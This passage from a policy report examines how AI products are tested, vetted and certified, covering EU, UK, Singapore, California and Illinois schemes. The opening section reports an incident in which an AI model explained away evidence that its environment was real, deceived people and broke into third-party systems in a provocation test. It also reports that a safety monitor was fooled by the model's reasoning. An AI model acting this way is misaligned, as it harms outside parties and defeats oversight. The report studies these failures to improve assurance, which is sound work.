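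Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the incident after editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unmistakable proof stopped it. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that its models had shown biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

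Anthropic concluded that the configuration error had exposed a second failure, misaligned behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. It could not find a single root cause for that behaviour but did identify one mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs. It now thinks that dropping the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

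This is Anthropic's account of its own failure, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. But the admission about training is easier to believe because it goes against Anthropic's interest.

More testing of the kind Anthropic already did would probably not have helped. It had never tested the model on a security exercise that the model could not solve within the rules and that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built a simulation of one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so this is not a rate for ordinary use.

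Vetting could have helped only if the examiner had looked beyond Anthropic to the partner's exercises. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. An examiner who tried to open a public website from inside one of them might have found the error in minutes. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

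### Giving credit for a good record

A developer with a good record might still deserve a shorter test. The earlier example of the hospital's limit of one wrong dose in 1,000 shows how much shorter it could be.

The hospital can describe its beliefs about the error rate with a Beta distribution, a curve defined by two numbers that work like counts. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. Each wrong dose adds one to the first number, and each correct dose adds one to the second. After *n* correct doses and no errors the distribution is Beta(1, 1 + *n*), and the probability that the error rate is below one in 1,000 is

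1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 95% at 2,994 doses, almost exactly what the zero-failure rule requires.

Suppose the hospital vets the developer, is satisfied with its record, and starts from Beta(1, 2000) instead. The probability becomes 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺²⁰⁰⁰, and 995 correct doses are enough. If two pharmacists each take three minutes to check a dose, the shorter test saves 200 hours of their time.

The saving comes entirely from the assumption about the record. Starting from Beta(1, 2000) means counting the record as 1,999 error-free trials of this software on this hospital's letters. The hospital would be 86% confident that the software met the limit before testing it at all. If past results are only partly relevant, it should count each one as a fraction of a new trial:

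| Value of each past result | New error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| The same as a new trial | 995 |
| Half a new trial | 1,994 |
| A tenth of a new trial | 2,794 |
| Nothing | 2,994 |

**Easier tasks.** Suppose the developer earned its record on typed letters, but this hospital's doctors write by hand. The record may then be irrelevant. If so, 995 correct doses would justify only 63% confidence instead of 95%, and software exactly at the limit would pass the short test 37% of the time. Software that got one dose in 100 wrong would almost certainly still fail, so the short test can still catch very bad products. The main danger is from products a little worse than the limit.

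Counting an irrelevant record can also hide a warning. If one of the 995 doses is wrong, the hospital should be only 26% confident that the software meets the limit, but the calculation still gives 80% when the record is included.

Anthropic's August risk report argued, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's current models were unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment. It acknowledged that this evidence was limited because a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The four incidents do not refute the report's claim, which is about a much worse problem, but they show why the limitation matters. In the simulated security exercise, four Claude models from the previous generation took severely harmful actions in 21% to 39% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82%, far more than someone averaging the earlier models' rates would have predicted.

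A record can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better in the simulation, at 31% and 33%, and took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know someone is testing them. Cotra raises a similar doubt about companies' alignment scores, since it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, 1,999 clean results could provide no evidence of safe behavior outside the tests, even when the tasks look identical.

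### When two checks miss the same fault

A buyer who has both a test report and a vetting report may assume that the tester and the vetter make mistakes independently. If they do, and the tester misses 20% of serious faults while the vetter misses 30%, both will miss 6% of them.

But suppose that one serious fault in ten is missing from the company documents that both examiners use to decide where to look, so both miss it. Even if each examiner still misses the same share of faults overall, together they now miss about 12% of faults, twice as many as before. Hiring a third examiner to read the same documents would not bring the figure below 10%.

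Reviews of AI companies often depend on the company's documents in this way. For example, a second team reading only Anthropic's internal risk report would have had the same blind spot as Jurkovic and colleagues. An earlier METR review also used separate evidence, including METR's own tests, which changed its view of Anthropic's February conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the company's evidence alone.

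Automated checks can also miss the same problems as human reviewers. Anthropic uses one of its models to search records of other models' work for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff in July, so their agreement with the monitor would have added very little evidence.

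Sometimes testing and vetting are both sound but don't cover the place where the problem is. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester using the public chatbot could have found the filters working, and a vetter could have found a sensible policy requiring them. To discover the gap, someone had to list every way people reached the models and test each one.

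### When a vetted developer can do less testing

Lighter testing makes sense when the record closely matches the new use and a mistake would be visible and easy to reverse. Suppose the hospital has counted errors in the dose software for two years, and the developer releases an update that changes only how the program displays results. The hospital could test 995 doses instead of 2,994. If it found any error, it should stop relying on the record and start a full test on new letters.

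It matters that the hospital did the counting, because a developer that can avoid 1,999 trials by having a clean record has a good reason not to write down its errors. Credit should therefore depend on results that customers or other outsiders collected or can at least check.

It is a known mistake to excuse a new system from testing because its maker did well with earlier ones. American regulators made this mistake with Boeing's MCAS software, and the FDA concluded from its precertification pilot that appraising a company could not replace product reviews for all moderate-risk software. A frontier model that is substantially more capable than its predecessors is new in this sense, so its developer's record, however good, should not reduce the testing for dangerous abilities or reckless behaviour.

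Vetting can still improve those tests by helping testers decide what to test. If an examiner had learned before the release of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had dropped the exercises in accepting failure, she could have told the testers to give the model tasks it could not complete.

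## Who approves the testers and what a certificate is worth

A hospital that reads a test report or a vetting report is relying on people it has never met. Few purchasing committees know how to judge a laboratory themselves. In most industries, someone else approves the testers, and buyers look for a certificate.

### The chain behind a certificate

ISO and IEC wrote the standard behind Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, examined the audit firm Schellman and recognised it as competent to certify companies. Schellman examined Anthropic and issued the certificate. Customers who see it are relying on all of these organisations, and have probably never heard of most of them.

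| Link | Its job | What happens if it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Decides what a product or company must do | Competent testers carefully check the wrong thing |
| Accreditation body | Checks that testers and certifiers are competent and impartial | Bad certifiers can issue the same certificate as good ones |
| Laboratory or certifier | Examines the product or company | Faulty products pass |
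| Certificate | Records what the examiner covered, and against which standard | Buyers apply it to versions or uses that nobody examined |
| Buyer | Reads the certificate and decides how far to rely on it | A hospital takes proof of good paperwork for proof of accuracy |

A single lax certifier can do a lot of damage if suppliers can choose their certifier. Suppose 100 companies each make a fracture detector and 20 of the products are unsafe. Two certifiers each pass 95% of safe products, but the strict one passes 10% of unsafe products and the lax one passes 50%. The suppliers of safe products divide evenly between them, while all 20 suppliers of unsafe products go to the lax one. It certifies 38 safe products and 10 unsafe ones, so 21% of the products it certifies are unsafe. A buyer who relies on its certificate is about as likely to get an unsafe product as one who picks at random from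 all 100.

An accreditation body could discover the difference by sending both certifiers the same few products, some with known faults, and comparing the verdicts.

### The rules for laboratories and certifiers

ISO and IEC publish separate rules for each kind of examiner. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty in its results and compare them with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems. These bodies may not sell advice on such systems, and the people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

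Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and are not allowed to sell testing or certification. They also examine one another, which helps a certificate from one country gain acceptance in another. No higher body oversees them all, so O'Neill's point that somebody has to trust the checkers applies here.

Accreditation covers a list of specific activities, called its scope. A laboratory accredited to test the electrical safety of CT scanners may know nothing about software that reads the scans. A hospital should therefore ask to see the scope as well as the accreditation logo.

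In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It specifies what their auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate how long an audit should take. Schellman had certified Anthropic six months earlier, under the general rules. Its audit may have been excellent, but no international standard then defined what such an auditor should know.

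These rules work best when there is an accepted method to check. Several laboratories could run the same fracture detector on the same scans, and an accreditation body could see whether their results agreed. It would have much more trouble accrediting a laboratory to decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because experts still disagree about how to test for that.

### Checking the auditors' finished work

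Accreditation bodies watch some audits, but they mainly assess whether an organisation is able to do good work. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which looks closely at the work itself. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or ban auditors. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for the board, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

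In 39% of the past audits that the board's inspectors reviewed in 2024, and 46% the year before, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. An opinion without enough evidence may also still be correct. But these firms belonged to an old profession with detailed rules, and they knew that inspectors might read their files. New AI auditors with less supervision would probably not do better.

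Inspection of this kind suits frontier AI because it does not depend on a settled test method. An inspector can ask why a team stopped after two weeks, or why it accepted the developer's choice of transcripts. The inspector would need access to confidential material, and would also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that provision did not become law.

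### Which systems need outside assessment in Europe

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal version of the chain. It uses "notified bodies", organisations that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 31*, they must be independent of AI providers, have enough expertise of their own and carry liability insurance. They also may not do consultancy that could compromise their judgement (SpringLex, *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies*).

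Only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk need assessment by a notified body. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A fracture detector | A notified body, because medical-device law already requires one | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in other regulated products | It depends on the product's own law; some makers can assess themselves if they follow approved standards that also cover AI | 2 August 2028 |
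| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied approved standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Software for hiring, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

A European hospital might therefore buy a fracture detector that outsiders have assessed and applicant-ranking software that only its maker has assessed. The European Commission's *Article 43* confirms that every category on the Act's list of sensitive uses except biometrics follows "internal control", meaning self-assessment. This is hard to justify for hiring software, because applicants did not choose it, cannot inspect it, and may never find out if it rejects them unfairly.

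The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, largely because the first links in the chain were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. This one covers a provider's quality management, so it is another standard for procedures. The rest are still in development.

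Governments were late too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine member states had named both the authority that approves notified bodies and the one that polices products on the market, while six had named neither.

Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a provider of a biometric system has to use a notified body while the relevant standards are missing. Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them fully can choose to assess itself, so finishing them could reduce the amount of outside assessment. That would be reasonable if the standards contained clear numerical limits that are easy to check later, but risky if they leave much to the provider's judgement.

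### Who the notified bodies are

DEKRA (2026), a large testing company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had examined the company. An accredited body can issue certificates under the Act only after a member state has also designated it and notified the Commission. DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, which the EU has since postponed by 16 months.

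To avoid a shortage of assessors, the European Union is temporarily letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI inside those products, provided certain aspects of their independence and competence have been checked. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin. The arrangement makes sensible use of existing expertise, though a team that knows hip implants well may know little about machine learning. New designation codes that distinguish between kinds of AI should help buyers. A hospital, for example, will be able to check whether the body that assessed its fracture detector is designated for software that processes images.

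Providers can normally choose any notified body, which was also one of the weaknesses of the old arrangement in Gujarat. The 2026 changes make a narrow exception for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but a body that does poor work can lose the assignment immediately. The Commission should consider extending this arrangement to all notified-body assessments.

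Notified bodies may also differ less if they follow the same steps. The German technical association VDE describes a draft standard, prEN 18285, that would set out common stages for an assessment and the evidence an assessor needs for each requirement.

Even after August 2028, a buyer will have to check whether a detector has been assessed under the AI Act. A detector that was lawfully on sale before that date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. In 2029 a hospital could be comparing two legal detectors, only one of which has passed such an assessment. The rule spares suppliers from redoing old work but also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

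### The Code of Practice and external evaluators

General-purpose models do not need a notified body. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days.

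While negotiators were still drafting the Code, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued for stricter rules. It proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code kept roughly that length of search but added the exception for similar models. The paper also proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators. The Code instead describes the expertise and security an evaluator should have, and lets the developer decide who qualifies.

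Their best argument concerns the many small European firms that build products on other companies' models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up with twelve employees has to accept a large AI developer's terms. If each start-up had to examine the underlying model, they would all pay for much the same work, and most could not get the necessary access. They could all use one outside assessment instead.

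Soder and Oueslati also ask why AI models should be exempt from outside assessment when syringes and boilers are not. The comparison is less convincing, because boilers are tested against an agreed pass mark, which does not yet exist for many of the dangers of AI.

A developer could abuse the search exemption because it runs the search itself. It could offer a low fee or allow only three days for the work, then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could prevent this by keeping a list of evaluators and contacting them itself.

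The European Parliament points out that signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so a signature should reassure a customer less than a certificate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models and check for itself, although Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff.

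### Britain starts with the people

Britain has no comparable law, and its government has concentrated on improving the market for assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, the government estimated that this market had more than 524 companies, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed around 12,500 people. It thought their contribution to the economy could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. But firms that offer third-party assurance make up a fairly small part of the market, and the government admits that nobody knows how good the services are. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

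The government considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Professional certification or registration.** An individual shows that she has the skills to assess AI.
- **Process certification.** A firm gets a quality mark for a particular procedure, such as its method of auditing for bias.
- **Accreditation.** UKAS, the national accreditation service, approves the firm as a whole.

The UK government chose to start with individuals rather than processes or firms. Best practice is still changing, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist and discourage firms from improving their methods. The government also looked at a similar scheme for cybersecurity products, in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms found the cost prohibitive. Accrediting firms seemed premature because there were few standards to accredit them against, and their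 services varied too much for general requirements. UKAS was already running a pilot for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers only a small part of the market.

Under the roadmap, a consortium would write a code of ethics, define the necessary skills and work out what information assessors need from their clients. A professional certificate would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, but the government set no date for it. The government also promised £11 million to develop new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

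Starting with individual assessors makes some sense, because a skilled assessor can recognise a bad test even if no standard forbids it. But a qualification does not give her the right to see the evidence or publish the result. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and they still filed dishonest reports. Britain could train excellent assessors and still get poor reports if it does not change the contracts they work under.

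For *Going pro?* (2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work in or closely with AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify or accredit assessors. Some welcomed standards for the consistency they bring, while others said that standards restrict what an assessor looks at. The interviewees also warned that certification would not solve all the field's problems. This warning is worth taking seriously because many of them would benefit from belonging to a recognised profession.

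Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, because assessing banking software requires different knowledge from assessing social media. They also use "third-party" more strictly than ISO and IEC do. Their glossary defines a reviewer who has a contract with the company under review as a second party. By that definition, most of the certificates discussed here come from second parties. A buyer can avoid the confusion by asking who hired the reviewer.

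### Singapore starts with the tests

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI, in fields including health care and finance. The UK government says the pilot was meant to help codify emerging practice in technical testing.

The participants found that ready-made test data was rarely good enough, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Both findings would help anyone writing a standard, and a committee would have had difficulty reaching them without running some tests.

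The pilot issued no certificates for buyers to look for, and organisations that volunteer for testing are probably more careful than most. Still, Singapore's order of testing before accrediting testers seems better for generative AI, because accreditation bodies will be able to judge testers more reliably once the testers have found methods that work.

### What a company gains from a certificate

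A certificate can be valuable to a company even if no customer reads it. In Europe, a supplier cannot legally sell some products without a certificate from a notified body. Elsewhere, a certificate may help a company win government contracts, get insurance or defend itself in court.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic protection against hacking, shows what a certificate can be worth. Since 2014 the government has required the certificate for some contracts that involve sensitive information. Small British organisations that certify all their operations can also get cyber insurance with the certificate. The government says organisations with the scheme's protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. An insurer can therefore use the certificate to identify lower-risk customers, although the figure does not prove that the scheme prevents attacks, because careful organisations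 are more likely to join.

In court, a certificate is usually evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. A new EU directive on liability for defective products, which covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule and causes the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, the court will presume that the product was defective. Following the rules does not create a presumption that the product was sound, so a supplier can have every required certificate and still lose. Some proposals in California would instead give legal protection to developers certified by a state-approved verifier.

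As certificates bring more benefits, suppliers are more tempted to look for a lenient certifier. If a hospital uses a certificate only to choose between two products, a careless supplier without one loses a sale. The supplier may spend a great deal to get a certificate without fixing the product if it also determines whether the supplier can enter the market or must pay compensation. Governments should therefore strengthen supervision of certifiers before attaching new benefits to certificates.

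### The PIP breast implants

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what it actually guarantees. An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no errors large enough to mislead investors, but many people take the approval to mean that the company is honest and financially sound.

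In medicine, this kind of misunderstanding can injure people. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. The implants carried the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in Europe, and a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system.

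TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. She argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on any sign that a device might not meet the requirements. Schmitt lost her case. In 2021, however, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

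Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided the expectation gap into three parts in 1993: the public may expect something no auditor could provide, the rules may demand too little, or the auditor may not follow the rules. Each part needs a different solution. The women with PIP implants expected something reasonable, since a laboratory could have identified the silicone from a sample. After the scandal, the EU changed its rules to require notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

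An AI examiner can do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account under a false name and checking whether the product behaves like the version the developer supplied. The examiner should also state prominently on the certificate what it did not check. A hospital is less likely to misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if the first page includes the sentence "We did not measure how many fractures this software misses."

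### Too few testers

There is no reliable count of the people who can examine a frontier model. Developers have repeatedly turned to the same few organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. METR's investigation of OpenAI relied on three people. Firms that do more ordinary audits told the UK government that they too struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and standards. They mostly train auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce or expensive.

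Accreditation could make this worse at first. After the PIP scandal, the EU made it harder to become a notified body for medical devices and required existing bodies to apply again. Too few gained approval in time to reassess all the devices on the market. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because hospitals might otherwise have run out of some of them. The stricter rules were justified, but the EU introduced them faster than the notified bodies could handle.

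As with testing and vetting, the fixed cost of accreditation would burden small groups most. Accreditation that required one full-time employee would occupy a sixth of the staff in a group of six. If every AI tester needed full accreditation next year, large accounting and certification firms would probably qualify first, although the small groups have more experience with frontier models.

Soder and Oueslati, by contrast, argue that a legal requirement for outside assessment would assure new testing organisations of customers, and that accreditation would give developers more confidence in sharing secrets with them. They also want governments to support new testers with grants and competitions. They seem right over several years, because few people will train for a profession that may not exist, but a requirement cannot create experienced testers by the date it takes effect.

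Governments can accredit laboratories to test fracture detectors now, since the methods exist and many university hospitals have the skills. For frontier AI, they could give capable groups a provisional licence that covers one kind of test, such as hacking or biology, and pay for the paperwork. Inspectors could read each group's files after every job and withdraw the licence if the work was careless. The inspectors would have to come from the same small pool of experts, but reading a file takes much less time than repeating a test.

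## Schemes in the United States: state laws, federal proposals and company pledges

The United States has no national counterpart to Europe's notified bodies, but it gained several partial schemes during 2026. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire auditors, but no state agency approves those auditors. California will approve auditors, though developers there won't have to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors sooner than Illinois requires, but they face no penalty if they don't.

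The table compares these schemes with the federal review of models before release and with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA. No such body exists yet, so the last row describes FINRA itself.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who chooses and pays the tester | What the tester sees | What follows a failure | Who oversees the tester |
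|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's verifiers | The verifier proposes its methods and a state agency reviews them | The developer, if it wants a verifier | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing automatic, though a court can consider an audit | The Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois's yearly audit | The developer, on topics listed in the law | The developer | All material reasonably necessary, without redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No particular body |
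| Federal review before release | The administration, in a framework still unpublished in September 2026 | Federal agencies do the review themselves | The model, about a month before release | No published rule | The White House and Congress |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 | The developer | Whatever its contract allows | No penalty | Mainly the developer's own board |
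| FINRA | The industry body, with a government regulator's approval | The body sends its own examiners, and members' fees pay for them | Any records it demands from a member | A fine, suspension or expulsion | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

In three of the five rows, the developer picks and pays its own examiner, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors filed false reports. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who hopes to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient.

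Neither state has set a pass mark for models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Both states' laws deal mainly with companies' procedures, which auditors already know how to check.

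### Private regulators under licence

The idea behind state-approved verifiers goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete by finding better or cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and could withdraw a licence.

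For example, a state might decide that fracture detectors must miss no more than 10 fractures in 100. One private regulator tests each product in a laboratory before sale, and another checks a sample of hospital scans every month. After a year, the state finds that products under the first regulator miss 14 fractures in 100 and products under the second miss 8. It can then withdraw the first regulator's licence, without having to guess beforehand which method would work better.

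The threat of a regulator losing its licence is essential, because suppliers would otherwise choose whichever regulator demanded the least. But the state can judge regulators by results only if failures happen often enough to count, as fractures do in hospitals. If a frontier model causes a catastrophe once in 20 years, a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about which regulator is careless. The state would have to examine the regulators' work directly, which requires some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

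### How SB 813 lost its immunity

In 2025 California legislators replaced the contents of SB 813, originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, with a plan for private AI regulators. The plan kept most of Hadfield and Clark's design but made certification voluntary. Developers who obtained it would have received protection in court. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that this protection shrank as the bill changed.

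| Version | Who approves the private body | What certification does for a developer that someone sues |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | The attorney general | It is a complete defence |
| Next version | The attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| Later versions | A new state commission | The presumption is gone |
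| Law of 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

If a certified chatbot told a nurse the wrong dose and a patient suffered kidney damage, the first version would have let the developer win by producing its certificate, even if the patient had emails proving that engineers knew about the fault. The second version would have let the patient use the emails to overcome the presumption. Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, the court weighs the audit alongside the emails and all other evidence.

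The main reason for a developer to volunteer for certification was protection in court. Suppose a company expects a 5% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $5 million, and certification costs $1 million. If certification provided a complete defence, that protection would be worth up to $5 million. If an audit only counted as evidence and made the company a tenth less likely to lose, it would be worth $500,000, and the company wouldn't buy it for that reason alone.

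A complete defence, however, gives a company less reason to be careful once it holds the certificate, because a company that can't lose in court saves less money by preventing accidents. The company also has a $5 million incentive to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people bear the loss if it finds one. The legislature was right to drop the defence while no verifier had a record of good work. A presumption that a patient can overcome might be reasonable later, if state inspectors have read the verifiers' files and found them sound.

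### Verifiers and registered auditors in California

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 who can become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. An applicant must explain its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but it can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds that include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

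Working groups will advise the agency on standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they also work for companies that the verifiers may assess, so the agency should publish each of their objections with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

The law does not require developers to use a verifier. It is not limited to frontier models, so a university laboratory that tests fracture detectors could apply for the state's designation. A hospital could then look for that designation when reading the laboratory's results. However, California will post a notice that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any AI system.

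Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring how many fractures a product misses would usually fall outside that definition.

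SB 813 uses the same definition, which legislators narrowed from earlier versions. In one, a covered audit assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. A California Assembly committee analysis describes another, in which auditors could also assess a model against an "advanced safety standard".

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard procedure. These requirements won't keep out incompetent auditors, but they are light enough for a nonprofit with six employees to meet without much trouble. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register.

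AB 1405's independence rules address several common conflicts of interest. Auditors cannot evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls can't later audit them. A firm must also keep people off an audit if they had a material role in its subject at the client within the past 12 months. The rules are weaker for auditors who move to a client. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final version only stops them from seeking one during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer days later.

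The law treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it makes the board responsible for judging AI audits, a subject that is fairly new to it.

The most useful clause may be the one requiring each report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. That would help a hospital avoid reading too much into an audit, but the auditor only has to give the report to the client. California should make the client publish at least this part.

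CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has already taken the step that Bogen expects. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The bill had broad support in the Illinois legislature,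 passing 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes part of the gap that would have let small reasoning models fall below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Computing power used to answer questions still doesn't count. The revenue test would also exempt a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product, even if it used a very dangerous model in-house.

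From 1 January 2028, each covered company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework explains how the company handles ten subjects, including testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents and controlling the models its own staff use. An outside auditor checks every year whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the law.

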